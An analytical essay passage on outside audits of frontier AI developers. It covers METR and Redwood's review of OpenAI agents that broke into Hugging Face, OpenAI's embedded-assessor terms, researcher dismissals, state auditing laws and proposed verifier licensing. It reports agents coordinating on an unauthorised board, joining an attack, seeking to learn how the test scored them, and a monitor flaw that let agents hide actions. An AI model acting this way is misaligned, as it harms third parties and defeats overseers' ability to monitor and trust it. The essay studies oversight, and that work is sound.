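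Fees are less of a problem here than they were in Gujarat. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. A company can still decline to invite an unpaid evaluator back, and METR has acknowledged that this arrangement gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that anyone with the expertise to do these assessments has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. He is probably right while the field has only a few dozen organizations.

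### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three at first had only two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

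METR published the findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test scored them, and less at stealing the answers.

Three people working ten hours a day would each have to read a message about every nine seconds to get through 70,000 in six days. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. He also said the investigators lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together.

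Mother Jones concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the weakness affects some conclusions much more than others. If an AI agent reports that 40 messages discuss breaking into a server, a person can read them and check whether the agent is right, but nobody reads another 40 that it overlooked. The investigation is therefore fairly good evidence for what it found but poor evidence that there was nothing else to find.

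The investigators also knew that something had gone wrong, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before they started. Reconstructing a known break-in is easier than establishing that none took place, and a developer usually wants an evaluator's report to show that nothing is wrong. If the same three people had spent six days on an ordinary month of OpenAI's records and found nothing, their report should not have been very reassuring.

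Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide many of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

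### The promises of September

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside it, and promised them "employee-like access". These evaluators could see a model during training, when the developer can still change it easily, instead of receiving the finished product shortly before release.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first such partnership. Accenture's evaluators were to have employee-like access, more than outside testers had usually received. But another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release. Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts this combination of roles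 for auditors of company accounts. Accenture may still report honestly, but a damning report could reduce demand for a product it helps promote.

An opinion article in the Financial Express says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The article says that a company may need to withhold details of a dangerous ability. It suggests that someone independent with security expertise should decide what to cut, and that the public version should still include the evaluator's conclusion and the reason for each cut.

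On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by hiring a lenient evaluator or ignoring a strict one.

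### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy this requirement. It covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act does not require an outside audit.

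Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which became law in 2026. It requires an independent auditor to check whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The developer still writes the framework and hires the auditor.

When a company is audited against its own framework, the result depends on what it promised there, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on what the company set for itself. Suppose one company promises outside testers at least 20 business days with each new model, and another promises them "the time we consider adequate". If both allow four days, the auditor should fail the first company and pass the second. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. It can also change a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient, though California requires it to publish any important change, with its reasons, within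 30 days.

This is a systems audit with the usual limits, but an auditor with access to company records could learn whether the company had ignored its own rules, as Loblaw did with its supplier code. Testing a model would not show this, because the model can refuse dangerous requests even if the company never ran the checks it told the public it would run.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Companies would still choose their auditors, but the auditors' names would be on a public list. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. This protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but it would also make it harder for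 people harmed by a carelessly certified developer's model to win compensation.

### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend partly on employees who will tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

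The researchers say OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were pretexts, and that it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI thought he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

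OpenAI denies this account, saying that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that OpenAI described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

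These statements don't show who is right. OpenAI needs some rules, because an evaluator could carry valuable secrets to a rival, and an employee might have broken them. But other employees have to decide what to say to evaluators without knowing which version is true, so their safest choice is to say little. Losing their tips would be serious if tips matter as much here as in exposing company fraud. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who talk.

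### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Organization | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring records |
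| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Access to internal models and systems |

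Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a program rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It makes sense to examine this stage because a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which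 employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rules for two reports that Apollo will publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can check. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

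Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about its narrower terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to cut non-public information from the report. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

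METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI agreed to open. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and asked to study internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second, broader review of its monitoring, but the two organizations have not settled its scope.

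Goodfire's work for OpenAI is consulting and hardly counts as an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This may make the models safer, and OpenAI deserves some credit for hiring a good consultant. The public will learn much less than it would from an audit, because Goodfire is helping with the work that an auditor would check.

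### Is this employee-like access?

Many safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked readers to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

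All three of the dismissed researchers said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. thezvi welcomed the pilots and thought the assessors well chosen, but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the check that Illinois requires.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments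 under the White House accord.

Outside testers rarely saw training records before 2026, and OpenAI agreed to let most of the assessors describe their own limits, which a company interested only in appearances might have refused. But the absence of industry standards doesn't explain why the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised two months earlier, since no standard prevented him from offering access to Slack.

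Without Slack access, an assessor can still find a problem in the training transcripts, which show what a model did, but probably won't learn that the company already knew about it. Messages between employees might show, for example, that someone had noticed the problem in March and that a manager had decided not to look into it.

### Grading the audit

Apollo's report, Transluce's report and a report on a four-day test might all contain the sentence "we found no serious problems", and a busy reader could easily give them the same weight. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) partly to address this problem. When AVERI launched in January 2026, he and more than 30 other researchers proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading audits rather than companies.

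The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1, the lowest, as roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4, the highest, would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries, so it would have to hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The levels in between require progressively more access and stronger evidence.

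The grades are useful because different readers need different amounts of assurance. A firm that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parcels may be content with Level 1. Two governments that have agreed not to train a certain kind of model need much more, since each will suspect the other of cheating. Brundage expects large customers and insurers to ask for audits even where the law does not require them. An insurer could, for example, refuse business interruption cover to a company that relies heavily on an unaudited model. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have more reason than most readers to care whether an audit works.

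AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents those donors as people who know what happens inside the companies and want more accountability. That may well be true, but they also work for the companies AVERI wants to see audited, so it is right to disclose the connection.

The levels mostly describe what an auditor could see and do, not how often she would find a fault. AuditBench showed that more access does not always help. A Level 3 audit could therefore have a lower detection rate than its grade suggests, and readers might trust it more because of the grade. The grades would be more informative if someone regularly tested auditors at each level on models with planted faults.

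### Licensed verifiers and the credit rating agencies

Another proposal would have private bodies do the auditing under a government licence. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom calls them independent verification organizations, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023. The government would set the outcomes developers must achieve, such as keeping a particular harm below a certain level, and the verifiers would check whether developers had achieved them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and certified developers would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standard.

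The reasoning is that governments are good at deciding how much risk the public should bear but slow at working out how to measure it. Several verifiers competing for clients might invent better tests than a single agency would and update them as quickly as the models change. Freedman also hopes to separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks the scheme would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, much as the verifiers would have licences. But a strict agency lost business at once, while a lenient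 one might not suffer for a decade, and even then not enough to threaten its survival.

He adds that some customers might not mind a lenient verifier. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because she could lose the building. A business buying an AI model may care more about the model's features than about strict verification, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

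Defenders of the scheme can reply that a verifier's licence depends on how its clients' models turn out, so a verifier that certifies dangerous models should eventually go out of business. Hadfield and Clark would also let a verifier penalise a developer directly. But Scholl says that under Fathom's plan, a verifier could only withdraw its certificate and lose the client.

The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier more when the loss is larger and could come sooner. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $2 million a year by going easy on its clients, with a one in five chance that this leads to a disaster after ten years and costs it a licence worth $40 million. Leniency is profitable, because the verifier gains $20 million over the decade against an average loss of $8 million. Now suppose the regulator retests some of the certified models every year, with a 10% chance each time of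 exposing the verifier, which would then lose its licence even if no disaster had occurred. The average loss in the first year is $4 million, twice what the verifier would gain from leniency.

Scholl also considers assigning verifiers to developers at random, an idea also proposed for the rating agencies. He objects that a verifier with guaranteed clients has no reason to develop better tests. In Gujarat, though, auditors with randomly assigned plants still competed, because their pay depended on accuracy. A regulator could similarly reward verifiers for finding planted faults. This would work for faults that someone knows how to plant, but it would not show which verifier is best at finding a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

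Scholl's comparison is a strong argument against letting developers choose a verifier whom nobody checks until something goes wrong, but a weaker one against private verifiers in general, since a government agency with four days and no access to training records would do no better.

### Terms that would make a clean report informative

An evaluator's right to reveal that a company has cut something from a report can matter as much as access. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and an evaluator finds 60% of these faults and raises no false alarms. If she can publish everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 4.3%. If the company can quietly remove half of her bad findings, a clean report based on the same tests lowers the chance only to 7.2%, because 70% of the faulty models now get one.

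If the company can remove findings but the evaluator can say that the cuts affected her conclusions, readers know not to treat the report as clean, and the figure for the remaining clean reports returns to 4.3%. Apollo and Transluce both have the right to say this, which METR and Redwood lacked in the summer review. The company could weaken that right by demanding harmless cuts in every report until readers ignored the warnings. An evaluator should therefore state which conclusion each cut affected, even if she cannot reveal what the company removed.

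The ban on publishing results about internal models is a worse problem, because the public report can't make up for it, however it is worded. The public will learn nothing from a clean Transluce report about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where an agent may have access to the company's code and computers. The Safety and Security Committee will see those results, but Transluce's terms don't specify what the committee must do with them.

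An evaluator also needs some control over what she examines. If a developer has carried out twenty training runs and picks the one she sees, a clean result is weak evidence about the other nineteen. METR's agreement is better because it covers the largest run, which a developer can't easily choose for its good results. METR decides what to look for in that run. Random selection from a complete list of runs would be better still, if someone could confirm that the list was complete.

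More time would help, though more for some questions than others. Three people needed six days to learn a good deal about one attack that was already known. Apollo's third claim, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, covers a vast number of conversations over many months. Four months may be enough to find a counterexample, but six people can't read everything in that time, so a report that finds no subversion will be only as reliable as the automated search behind it. Apollo could test the search by hiding some invented examples of subversion in the records and publishing how many the search finds.

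Finally, somebody has to act on a bad finding. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had consequences partly because it was public. Altman made his promise soon after its details came out. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general cited the attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A finding that only the company sees has no such effect unless the company has committed in advance to act on it.

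A developer could make the evaluators' terms enforceable by writing them into its own safety framework. If it promised there to disclose every request for access it refused, and to hold back a model until it had dealt with any serious finding, California could fine it for breaking those promises and an auditor in Illinois would have to check whether it had kept them.
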